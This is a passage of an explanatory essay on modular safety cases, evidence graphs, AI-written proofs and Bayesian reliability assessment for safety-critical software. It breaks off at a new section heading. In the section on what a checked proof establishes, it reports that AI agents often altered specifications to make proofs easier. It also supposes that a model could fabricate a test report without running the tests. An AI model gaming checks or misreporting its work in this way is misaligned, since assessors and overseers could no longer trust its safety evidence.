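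For each module, the engineers record what it guarantees and what each guarantee depends on. The group calls these records dependency–guarantee relationships. For the reversers, they might look like this:

| Module | Guarantee | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel sensing | No false signal lasts a fifth of a second | Airlines maintain the sensors at the stated interval |
| Shared computer | No program can alter another's data | The memory settings match those in the tests |
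| Reverser program | It never opens the reversers in flight | Both guarantees above, and a correct filter time |

One module's guarantee can satisfy another's dependency, forming a chain. If a new sensor can give false signals for half a second, the first guarantee fails, and the engineers can follow the chain to the reverser program. They have no reason to reopen the argument for the shared computer.

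This works only if the engineers have recorded every dependency that matters. In the trial they looked for dependencies by hand, which the group considered adequate for the assurance the argument needed. Fenn and colleagues thought higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

The engineers next write an argument for each module, though most of these arguments aren't about safety. The sensor supplier, for example, argues only that its signals meet the guarantee, and doesn't need to know what a false signal could do to the aircraft. The prime contractor, which assembles the whole system, connects the guarantees to the hazards, so the safety argument isn't complete until the contractor has joined the modules.

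### Joining module A to module B

In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues give an example in which module A holds the argument for a set of applications and module B holds the argument for the computer they run on. Module A needs support for the claim that the computer prevents undesired communication between applications. A claim about partitioning in module B provides that support.

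The simplest link is an away goal in A that names the partitioning claim in B. If B's owner later replaces that claim with two, one about memory and one about messages, the link no longer works. A's owner then has to revise A and have it reviewed again, although the applications have not changed.

Module A refers to a safety case contract, which records which claim in module B supports A and why that claim is sufficient. If B's owner splits the claim in two, the contract needs updating but A does not.

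The contract can accommodate the change only if B still provides what A needs. In the published example, a note deep in B's argument restricts the partitioning evidence to two partitions, p and q. If an application runs in a third partition, the contract is invalid regardless of its wording. The contract's writer therefore has to collect the restrictions from all relevant levels of B's argument and check them against A's needs.

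That check is difficult when different teams wrote the modules. B's argument might depend on the operating system being in a certain mode, while the team that wrote A may never have heard of the modes. The two descriptions can differ as long as both are true at the same time. Fenn and colleagues called this a known and complex issue that needed further work.

Contracts also don't remove all the work. If ten modules rely on B through ten contracts, someone may have to check all ten contracts when B's guarantee changes. The saving comes from not having to revise and review the ten arguments that rely on B. Kelly, a York researcher who worked with the group, had originally proposed recording contracts in tables. The group found that tables had no room for the reasoning connecting one claim to another, so it drew the contracts in GSN instead.

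Engineers write and check these contracts before approval, though other researchers have proposed contracts that computers evaluate during operation.

### The trial on a mission computer

The group tried the method on the mission computer of a military aircraft that the Ministry of Defence was buying from BAE Systems. The computer used a modular avionics architecture that already separated its applications. Engineers built a modular safety case for the software alongside the conventional one. This protected the aircraft project if the method failed, but it also meant the project didn't depend on the modular case for approval.

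The engineers completed a workable modular structure, and Fenn and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the approach was feasible for this kind of computer. As the number of modules grew, however, the links between them made the main argument hard to follow, so the group placed modules inside larger ones and allowed links only between modules in the same container.

It also proposed five criteria for deciding whether a system is suitable:

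- The expected changes disturb a modular case much less than a conventional one.
- Other projects can reuse parts of the system and their arguments.
- The design has separable parts, and engineers can show that these don't interfere with one another.
- Suppliers of bought-in components will provide the necessary evidence.
- The system is large and complex enough for the savings to repay the extra analysis.

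The last criterion excludes many small devices, even those that need very strong evidence. The others depend partly on predicting changes, and a team that predicts the wrong ones may pay for boundaries that never help.

The trial covered only software, and the engineers derived the dependencies from an existing design. Most importantly, the trial tested modular certification but not re-certification after a change, so the group had no measured saving to report.

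Evidence for safety cases in general is scarce. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. All three work at York, where much of this research began, so they have no obvious reason to understate the evidence.

### Later guidance and a truck's fuel gauge

The working group refined the process through further large trials and published a description of it in 2012. The process now had eight steps, four for building the modular case and four for assessing a change, rebuilding the affected modules, rejoining them and reviewing the result. Jaradat and colleagues tried to follow the description and found that its worked example gave the results of the impact analysis without explaining how to do one.

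Jaradat and colleagues applied the main steps to a fuel gauge system from the Swedish truck maker Scania. A wrong reading could leave a heavy truck without engine power and weaken its steering and brakes. One task in the software estimates how much fuel remains, and another switches on a warning lamp when the tank is less than 7% full. They gave each task its own safety case module.

The engineers then considered adding a display of the distance the truck could travel before running out. To stay within the existing limits on time and memory, they would merge the warning task into the estimation task and put the new display task in its place. The analysis identified six affected items: two claims about requirements, the whole warning module, a group of claims about internal interfaces, and two pieces of evidence that described the old code.

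The change was planned but still crossed a module boundary. The working group's advice to put likely changes inside one module would have favoured a single module for both tasks. Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge that a different division might have contained the change, but they prefer not to constrain the software's designers. They added version details to the contracts, such as which code a test had examined, to help engineers find outdated evidence. The checks were still manual, and the researchers didn't measure how long they took.

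The notation is still in use, and a volunteer group revised its modular symbols for the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). Tool support for contracts is uneven. According to *Standard support*, the open tool gsn2x handles all of the core notation but doesn't support contracts between modules.

### What a failed component can do to the others

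Contracts usually describe what components do when they work. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) asks whether that is enough for safety, using Concorde's tyres as an example. In normal operation, a tyre supports the aircraft's weight and passes heat into the wheel bay after take-off, and an engineer could list these effects as part of the interface between tyre and aircraft. But a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing. No description of normal operation would include that danger, and the same tyre might not pose it on another aircraft.

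Rushby concludes that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form. He also rejects certifying control software separately from whatever it controls. But he thinks two programs can be certified separately for use in the same aircraft, with each certification relying on assumptions about the other program.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. An engineer shows that the thrust reverser program works if the engine controller does, and that the engine controller works if the reverser program does. This argument is circular, and a careless version proves nothing, because both programs could misbehave from the start without contradicting either proof. Roughly, a sound version lets each program's guarantee at one moment depend only on what the other did before that moment. Rushby used a proof checker to verify a rule of this kind.

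Certification also has to cover what happens when a program fails. Rushby therefore separates normal guarantees from abnormal ones, which are weaker guarantees that still hold after a failure. In an invented example, the two programs might have these levels:

| Level | Engine controller | Reverser program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | Controls the engine and sends current thrust data | Follows valid commands and reports the reversers' position |
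| 1 | Controls the engine but may send no data | Keeps the reversers closed in flight but may report nothing |
| 2 | Shuts the engine down safely | Locks the reversers closed |

Suppose the engine controller stops sending data, which puts it at level 1. The reverser program also falls to level 1 and stops reporting the position. If the controller then shut down the engine because it had no position report, one missing message would have led to the loss of an engine. Rushby calls this a domino effect. To prevent it, engineers have to show that a component delivers level *i* or better whenever its own faults are no worse than level *i* and every component it interacts with delivers level *i* or better.

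Some familiar ways of making software reliable can make a modular safety case harder to build. For example, a component might wait for confirmation that another has received its data. If the second has failed, the first may wait forever. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress, even if that means some messages go missing.

The scheme depends on partitioning. A failed program may overwrite other programs' memory, so something outside it has to enforce the separation. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* later stated this as a requirement that components interact only through their known interfaces, even when there are faults or malicious components. On a multicore processor, competition for memory could let programs affect each other outside those interfaces.

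Rushby's analysis makes the working group's records more work to produce, because someone has to write and support the abnormal guarantees as well as the normal ones. He proposed it as a framework and did not report a trial, so he gives no estimate of what the extra work would cost.

### The objection that safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to this way of working. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, she and Thomas argue that most accidents involving software happen while the components are doing what their requirements specify, because the requirements are wrong or the components interact in a way nobody considered. Dividing the work among specialists who each analyse their own part won't reveal such problems, and neither will an argument written after the design is finished.

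The reverser filter shows how this could happen. The sensors, the filter and the reversers might all meet their guarantees, while the aircraft runs off a short, wet runway because its stopping distance assumed that the reversers would open a fifth of a second sooner. If nobody recorded the stopping distance as depending on the reverser program, every contract would pass inspection. (A delay that short would rarely matter by itself, but several small delays can add up.)

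Leveson and Thomas want engineers to analyse the complete system, including its operators, before they design the software. They recommend STPA, a hazard analysis method they helped create, which looks for unsafe control of the system as well as component failures. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare the cost or results of STPA with those of a modular safety case. DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from a company that assesses industrial safety, also criticises component-by-component assurance. But its own approach divides a system into levels too, so the disagreement is partly about what engineers examine at each level and across levels.

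Supporters of modular cases accept much of the objection. Rushby (2002), in a talk also called *Modular Certification*, describes safety as a system-level property, so he limits the aim to software inside a particular aircraft. Kelly takes the same view of safety in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* and warns that a badly chosen division can leave parts of the argument outside every module. In the working group's method, the top-level module deals with the system's hazards, and a separate argument must show that the system's functions are independent wherever the main argument assumes they are.

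These replies are convincing only if someone keeps the top-level analysis up to date. Graydon and Bate explain in *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* that contracts can't replace that analysis, because a component's developers have to guess what future systems will need from it, and no method can guarantee that they have listed every assumption. Graydon and Bate would reuse a component's argument only if its guarantees meet the new system's actual safety requirements, its recorded assumptions hold, and a fresh analysis finds nothing else in the new system that undermines the evidence.

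A change can't cost less than the fresh analysis it requires. In the earlier example, a change that disturbed 2% of the evidence cost $0.5 million. If engineers also had to repeat a $1 million hazard analysis of the whole system, the change would cost $1.5 million, which is three times as much but still far less than the $10.3 million for redoing everything. Leveson's objection therefore weakens the claim that cost could keep falling as changes get smaller, especially for very small changes, but keeping valid evidence about the parts would still save money.

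### Building the argument as the software grows

Leveson and Thomas also object to leaving the safety argument until the end, and many supporters of modular cases agree with them on this. In 2010, Ge, Paige and McDermid proposed an iterative process in which a team develops the software and its safety argument together. Modules would suit this process, because a team that had to revise a single large argument in every iteration would spend much of its time on parts that hadn't changed. A team using modules would still need enough of the design at the start to identify the main hazards.

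The practitioners who met Steghöfer and colleagues in 2019 similarly wanted to update only the affected part of a safety case after a change, and to let individual teams maintain their own parts of the argument. They were unsure how large a change had to be to justify a new argument. They also wanted to treat a supplier's component as a closed box with a safety contract, but in practice a car maker needed to see the component's design, safety requirements and safety case before it could use the component in its own argument.

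Yet none of the participants used modular safety cases. Steghöfer and colleagues presume that this was because the published methods depend on a particular architecture or require a particular notation and set of tools. The methods also didn't handle complex product lines, in which one safety case may have to cover many versions of a car. The participants wanted general guidelines they could adapt to their existing processes and tools. The focus group was too small to establish how rare modular cases are.

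## Using software to track, reuse and recheck evidence

Jaradat and colleagues traced the effects of their fuel gauge change by hand. Software can do this if somebody has recorded which items depend on which. It can also redo some of the invalidated work by rerunning tests and rechecking proofs. By 2026, language models could also write many of the proofs.

### A graph of ten items

These tools store evidence as a graph. Each requirement, piece of code, test, hazard or safety claim is a node, and each link records that one item relies on another. When an item changes, the tool marks as suspect every item that relies on it, directly or through other items.

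The table applies this to the thrust reverser program. The last column shows what happens when engineers add the filter for false wheel signals.

| No. | Item | Relies on | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard: the reversers open in flight | – | Reuse |
| 2 | Requirement: open only with a pilot's command and a wheel signal | 1 | Edit |
| 3 | Code of the reverser program | 2 | Edit |
| 4 | Tests of the requirement, with results | 2, 3 | Redo |
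| 5 | Coverage record | 3, 4 | Redo |
| 6 | Tests of the shared computer's partitions | – | Reuse |
| 7 | Claim: the program meets its requirement | 4, 5 | Review |
| 8 | Claim: no other program can alter its data | 6 | Reuse |
| 9 | Claim: the software never opens the reversers in flight | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Review |
| 10 | Claim: the aircraft stops within its stated distance | 2 | Review |

The filter changes item 2. Items 3, 4, 9 and 10 rely on item 2 directly, and items 5 and 7 rely on it through the code and tests. The team has to edit two items, redo two and review three, so only three of the ten stay untouched. But items differ greatly in cost, and the team keeps the evidence for the shared computer, which was the most expensive part in the earlier example.

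If a programmer only tidied the code, items 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 would become suspect. But once the tests passed and the coverage was complete, claim 7 would hold exactly as it did before, so the review could stop without reopening claim 9.

The count is accurate only if engineers have recorded the right links. If nobody had recorded that the stopping distance relies on the requirement, the tool would mark six items instead of seven and give no warning that one was missing. Engineers could guard against this by linking everything that might conceivably matter, but then the tool would mark almost every item as suspect after most changes.

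In *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) formalise an algorithm that marks each element of a safety case "revise", "recheck" or "reuse" after a system changes. It first works out which other parts of the system the change affects, then follows the links from those parts into the safety case. It marks an element "revise" if the element refers to something engineers have deleted, and "recheck" if it refers to any other affected part or relies on an element already marked "revise" or "recheck". It marks everything else "reuse".

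Their version also handles product lines, which modular methods could not do, according to the practitioners in Steghöfer's focus group. Ten optional features can produce 1,024 versions of a car, too many to analyse one at a time. In their example, a change to the visual warning in a lane-keeping system affects two claims and three pieces of evidence, but only in cars that have the visual warning. Shahin and colleagues proved that analysing the whole product line at once gives the same answer as analysing each version separately. The proof covers only the algorithm, so the analysis can still miss effects if engineers forgot to record a link.

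### Promised savings and measured ones

In *Software Certification and Software Certificate Management Systems*, Denney and Fischer (2005) proposed that NASA manage its evidence with a tool similar to Unix `make`, which recompiles only the files that depend on a changed file. The tool would manage certificates, each naming an item, a property of that item, and the person or program that certified the property.

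Certificates could depend on other certificates. For example, a component's certificate might depend on its tests, and the software that runs those tests might have its own certificate based on a code review. If someone found a bug in the test software, the system would revoke every certificate that depended on it. The system could also work out the effects of a change before anyone made it and estimate how long re-certification would take. NASA had reason to want this because re-certification time had limited changes to Space Shuttle code close to launch.

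Denney and Fischer wrote a position paper. They had built a basic browser that linked automatically generated code to its proofs, but they reported no savings. The comparison with make is also limited, because a computer can recompile a file by itself, while many certificates rest on a person's review or signature. Software can flag an outdated review, but the reviewer still has to repeat it.

The European project OPENCOSS (Open Platform for EvolutioNary Certification Of Safety-critical Systems) took up the same problem for railways, aircraft and cars from 2011 to 2015. Its aims closely resemble the argument of Sommerville and colleagues. According to its page in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, current practice would be prohibitively costly for coalitions of systems.

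In their paper on the project, de la Vara and colleagues define a chain of evidence as a set of related pieces of evidence, such as a requirement and the tests that engineers derived from it. They call the chain "evolutionary" because it can change and may then stop being adequate. For example, an accident in another system might reveal a new hazard halfway through development, which would affect the requirements, design and tests. Their planned tool would check that a chain was complete. They left it mainly to other partners to assess whether the pieces together supported the claim.

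OPENCOSS promised to reduce recurring certification costs substantially, and one of the problems it set out to address was that nobody measured re-certification costs. That problem persisted under its successor, AMASS, which built an open-source platform for modelling systems and managing evidence and safety cases. De la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle, in *Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, acknowledge that cost reduction is difficult to demonstrate directly because precise data are lacking. They argue instead that more reuse and more efficient design would indirectly show that costs could fall. This inference is weak, because a tool can make reuse easier and still cost more to learn and maintain than it saves.

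Companies tried the AMASS platform in 11 industrial case studies, covering 24 uses in aerospace, avionics, cars, railways and industrial automation. Engineers modelled the system's architecture in ten of the case studies and managed evidence in eight. Only one, on satellite control software, used impact analysis, the feature most relevant to re-certification.

The practitioners named 31 different benefits. Only two concerned reuse, which surprised de la Vara and colleagues. In two case studies, practitioners asked for better support for re-assessing a system. The trials show that engineers could use the platform on real systems, but provide almost no evidence about what later changes cost.

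The American defence research agency DARPA focused its Automated Rapid Certification Of Software programme on evaluators instead. DARPA's programme page, *ARCOS*, says that the amount of evidence can overwhelm human experts, whose evaluations then become superficial, incomplete or very slow. Evaluators also interpret vague requirements differently. And since they have no sound way to combine evaluations of separate parts, they re-evaluate each component for every system that uses it.

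ARCOS aimed to automate generating evidence, building safety cases and assessing how much confidence they deserve. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an ARCOS project that produces evidence as engineers design the software and stores it in a shared database called RACK. DARPA's page describes the aims of ARCOS but gives no measured reduction in time or cost. Automation could at least make evaluations more consistent, although someone would first have to decide what each vague requirement means.

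Research tools have continued to improve. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) present a tool that links a safety case to the engineers' models and finds which claims a change affects. They demonstrated it on an autonomous underwater vehicle. But nearly two decades after the NASA proposal, they still described inspecting engineering documents and models, and managing changes to them, as manual work.

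### Choosing which tests to rerun

Regression testing is easier to automate. Suppose the reverser program has 1,000 tests, and the team has recorded which code each one executes. If 120 of them execute the routine containing the filter, the team can rerun those and keep the results of the other 880. Engineers call a selection method safe if it never leaves out a test that the change could make fail.

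For a program with strict deadlines, a record of executed code is not enough to choose safely which tests to rerun. A test that never runs the filter can still fail because the filter has delayed another routine or moved it in memory. Partitions confine most such effects, so the team might rerun every test of the reverser program, plus the integration tests, but not the other applications' own tests.

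Selecting tests saves little when they run automatically. If the full set finishes overnight, rerunning all 1,000 costs less than arguing that 880 of them are unnecessary. Selection matters more for tests that need scarce hardware, a pilot or an aircraft.

### Repairing proofs

Machine-checked proofs suit an evidence graph particularly well. A proof assistant rejects any step that relies on an unstated fact, so nobody can forget to record a link between one proof and another. After a change, the computer rechecks the affected proofs, and people have to repair only those that fail.

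Repairing a proof can still take a lot of work. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) describes two changes to the seL4 kernel. Adding an operation that combined a few existing ones took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. The other change introduced a new way for programs to reply to messages. It affected less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke properties that the rest of the kernel relied on.

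Early in 2026, language models could do only part of this work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that could run on a company's own computers and proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from seL4 with it. The best earlier result was 27.06% on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general-purpose models that recognised an seL4 theorem but misused one of the project's specialised proof commands, and kept failing after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant.

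These figures soon became a poor guide to what AI could do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. If both researchers worked on it throughout, they spent a little over half a person-year, not counting the cost of running the agents. The proofs for seL4, a slightly larger kernel, took 20.5 person-years. The two projects proved different properties, so the ratio is only rough, but the difference is very large.

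The xv6 proof is also much longer, at about 1.6 million lines, or 240 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with about 23 for seL4. One reason is that the xv6 proof covers the compiled program and detailed hardware behaviour.

That choice makes maintenance harder, because recompiling xv6 after any change can move addresses and break proofs throughout the program. In the earlier formula for re-certification cost, M + a × C, this would push a, the share of evidence that engineers must redo, close to 1. Yet each time Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Partitions and contracts save money by reducing a, whereas the agents did so by making it cheap to redo even a large share of the evidence.

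The researchers still organised the proofs to limit how far changes spread. Each function has one file for its specification and another for its proof. A function's proof relies on the specifications of the functions it calls, not on their code. This arrangement is similar to the contracts in modular safety cases. Changing a specification took longest, because many files could depend on it. When the researchers had to find a suitable specification by trial and error, each attempt took about an hour.

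Other groups are studying repair directly. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests whether a proof still passes when only the program is rewritten, with a separate proof that the old and new versions are equivalent. The share that still pass measures 1 − a for this kind of change. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs faults in a compiler and updates the compiler's correctness proofs when a repair changes code they cover.

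*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports a harder case, involving a program that reclaims unused memory. The original proof assumed that older data never pointed to newer data, but a new feature made that false. The researchers and a coding agent had to replace the assumption and repair the proofs that used it without changing the final theorem.

Companies have since applied AI-written proofs to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that a team working with the company Theorem produced security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that, in a modelled computing environment, the programs do not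 crash when started from particular entry points with inputs under 64 MB.

Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of proof about the messaging app Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives a total of about 6.5 million lines and notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library. Neither project produced evidence for a safety certificate, but both dealt with a kind of compiled code that people could rarely afford to verify before.

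### When code becomes cheap

AI has also made the code itself much cheaper. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer, supervising the language model Claude, translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript programs and needs no safety certificate. If it did, and people inspected the new version at the speed in the CMCrossroads example, the inspection would take about 37,900 hours, or some 22 person-years.

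If AI makes development cheaper but evidence does not become cheaper too, certification will take a larger share of the total cost. Benediktsson estimates that SIL 3 software takes 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software, so if ordinary development costs 1 unit, the safety work costs 0.7, which is 41% of the total. If AI halved the cost of development and left the safety work unchanged, the total would fall to 1.2 units and the safety work's share would rise to 58%.

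If the cost of development fell by more than 30%, the safety work would cost more than development. The claim by Sommerville and colleagues could then become true for typical industrial safety software without certification getting more expensive. If AI halved both costs, however, the safety work's share would stay at 41%.

Cheap code may also lead firms to change their products more often, and each change needs its own evidence. Suppliers already sell tools for this. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a November 2026 post, presents a product that combines AI-written code with mathematical proof and with links from the code to its requirements.

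### What a checked proof establishes

A proof checker compares every step of a proof with fixed rules of logic and rejects any wrong step, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People need to trust the checker, which is a small program, but they don't need to trust the model or even read the proof.

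A test report describes something that happened, and a language model could write a convincing one without running any tests. An assessor can solve this by rerunning the tests on a computer that the model cannot alter, but passing them still doesn't show that they were the right tests.

A safety argument is harder to check because its steps are informal. No program can confirm that an argument has considered every way the software could open the reversers, so an expert has to judge, and may find a well-written argument with a missing case more persuasive than a clumsy but complete one. Research on AI-written evidence has the same difficulty. A computer can count the theorems a model has proved, but experts have to score requirements and safety arguments, and they may disagree.

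A proof establishes only what its theorem states, and the statement can be wrong or too weak. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich kept specifications and proofs in the same files, agents often changed a specification to make its proof easier. Near the end of the project, the researchers discovered that their crash-recovery theorem was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it didn't cover the data that a crash might damage. An agent had noted this in a long project document that the researchers had not read in full.

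The theorem also depends on a model of the hardware. While verifying xv6, the researchers found a mistake in the formal processor model they had adopted as their specification. The model allowed one core to restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. They found the mistake because it stopped them from completing a proof, so they might not have noticed a mistake that made proofs easier.

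Some properties leave out what users need most. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A program that never opened the thrust reversers at all would satisfy the claim that they never open in flight.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proving theorems to choosing what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the xv6 project supports it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can have bugs.

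This limits what cheaper proofs can do for aviation safety. If Rushby is right that flight software failures come from poor requirements, proofs that the code met its requirements would have prevented few or none of them. In the ten-item graph, software might eventually redo the code, the tests, the coverage record and the claim that the program meets its requirement. People would still have to decide whether a fifth of a second is the right delay, whether the new requirement keeps the reversers shut in flight, and whether the aircraft can still stop in time.

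## Letting safe operation count toward the next approval

Real use can test whether the requirements are right, which a proof about the code cannot do. For example, enough landings on short, wet runways might reveal that the thrust reversers open too late. Manufacturers already collect operational evidence, meaning records of how a system behaved in real use. If regulators counted this evidence toward approving the next version, that version might need less of the evidence that is expensive to produce.

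How much a record of safe operation should count toward the next approval depends on its length and on the failure rate it has to rule out. After the software changes, it also depends on whether the old version's record is still evidence about the new version.

### The limit of testing

Suppose software fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−pt). An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below p needs a test that software with a rate of p would pass only 5% of the time:

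e^(−pt) = 0.05, so t = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, this comes to three billion hours without a failure. The fleet of 100 aircraft in Rushby's example would take 10,000 years to fly that many hours.

Two 1993 papers set out this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

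Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent errors and leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

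Those data appear in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which derives the same limit with a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that feasible testing cannot make anyone confident of a very low failure rate unless they already had strong grounds for believing in it.

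The limit is much less severe for modest targets. A reactor shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 failure-free demands, which a team can simulate.

### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

Bayesian inference can combine earlier grounds for confidence with a record of safe operation. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives probabilities for how unreliable the software might be, and updates it as the record grows. But a complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people who are good at judging probabilities, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, soon find out whether they were right.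 Assessors of critical software rarely get that feedback. If they choose a prior because it makes the mathematics easy, they may unintentionally add optimism.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend. It then uses the worst prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor can defend a probability θ that the software is free of faults that could cause a safety failure, and nothing else. The claim to test is that it fails on at most a fraction b of demands. The worst prior has to place the remaining probability, 1 − θ, where it does the most damage to this claim. Software that fails much more often than b would probably have failed already, so a safe record largely rules it out. Software that fails less often than b satisfies the claim. The worst place is therefore just above b, where software passes n demands with probability (1−b)ⁿ. Bayes'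 rule then gives

confidence ≥ θ / (θ + (1−θ)(1−b)ⁿ).

With θ = 0.9, b = 10⁻⁴ and 10,000 safe demands, (1−b)ⁿ is about 0.37, and the confidence is at least 0.9/0.937, or about 96%. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 7,500 safe demands, a quarter of the 30,000 required by the classical calculation.

"Confidence" means different things in the two calculations. In the classical one, 95% confidence means that bad software would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. In the Bayesian one, it means there is a 95% probability that the software is good enough, given the record and the prior.

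*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied a version of this method to self-driving cars. The target was the American rate with human drivers in 2013, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target needs only 69 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, so the method can also make approval harder.

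The worst prior is a device for calculation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that such priors represent a pessimistic reading that the assessor's beliefs allow, not the beliefs themselves. Which prior is worst also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is pessimistic about one measure, such as a limit on the failure rate, can be optimistic about another, such as the chance of getting through the next year.

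### Extending use in stages

A regulator who cannot know whether a system will be safe for 30 years might still be able to judge the next six months. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) build on this idea in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, with a method they call confidence bootstrapping. Limited confidence justifies limited use, and if nothing goes wrong, the longer record justifies more use, and so on.

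Suppose the software has handled n demands safely and will face m more. If it has a fault that makes it fail with probability q per demand, the chance that it passed the first n is (1−q)ⁿ. The chance that it then fails at least once in the next m is 1 − (1−q)ᵐ. Bayes' rule gives

P(failure in the next m) = (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ[1 − (1−q)ᵐ] / [θ + (1−θ)(1−q)ⁿ].

Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all the doubt on a single value of q, so the assessor only has to find the value that makes this result largest. Before any use, n is zero and the worst value of q is 1, meaning the software fails on its first demand. With θ = 0.9, the chance of failure is then 10%.

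After 10,000 safe demands, that possibility is gone. A very small q would rarely cause a failure in the next 1,000 demands, so the worst value lies in between, at about one failure in 10,000 demands. Software with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 demands, and Bayes' rule then gives a 3.9% chance that the software in use has that rate. If it does, it has a 9.5% chance of failing in the next 1,000 demands. The worst-case chance of a failure in those demands is therefore 3.9% times 9.5%, or about 0.4%.

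| Safe demands so far | Worst-case chance of failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |

Once there is a record, the worst-case chance of failure depends almost entirely on the ratio of future demands to past ones. A reactor protection system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime and has passed 1,000 realistic tests therefore has the same 0.4% worst-case chance of failure. The ratio also limits how fast use can grow. If a regulator accepts a 1% chance of failure in each stage, each stage can be about 29% as long as all the safe operation before it. After 10,000 safe demands, the next stage can include about 2,900 more, and the record slightly more than doubles every three stages.

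Bishop and colleagues call the amount of further use that stays within the accepted risk the confidence horizon. They stress that it has to be converted into calendar time, which depends on the size of the fleet. If 100 vehicles have each made one trip a day for 100 days, the next 2,900 trips will take 29 days. If the manufacturer expands the fleet to 1,000 vehicles, it will use up the same allowance in three days. A regulator who approved "another month" without limiting the size of the fleet would then allow ten times the intended exposure.

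Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that staged confidence explains how aircraft certification already works. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights before approval, which cannot support a prediction about the more than 62 million flights the Airbus A320 family had made when the paper was written. Combined with high confidence that the software is fault-free, the tests might support a prediction about the first six months of a small fleet. Those flights then support a prediction about the next six months of a larger fleet.

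This is an interpretation of current practice, and regulators do not do the calculation. A type certificate also does not lapse after six months, so the next stage goes ahead unless the authority stops it, whereas a true staged scheme would require the authority's approval. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test whether the numbers support this account and whether certifiers find it plausible.

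### Carrying the record across a change

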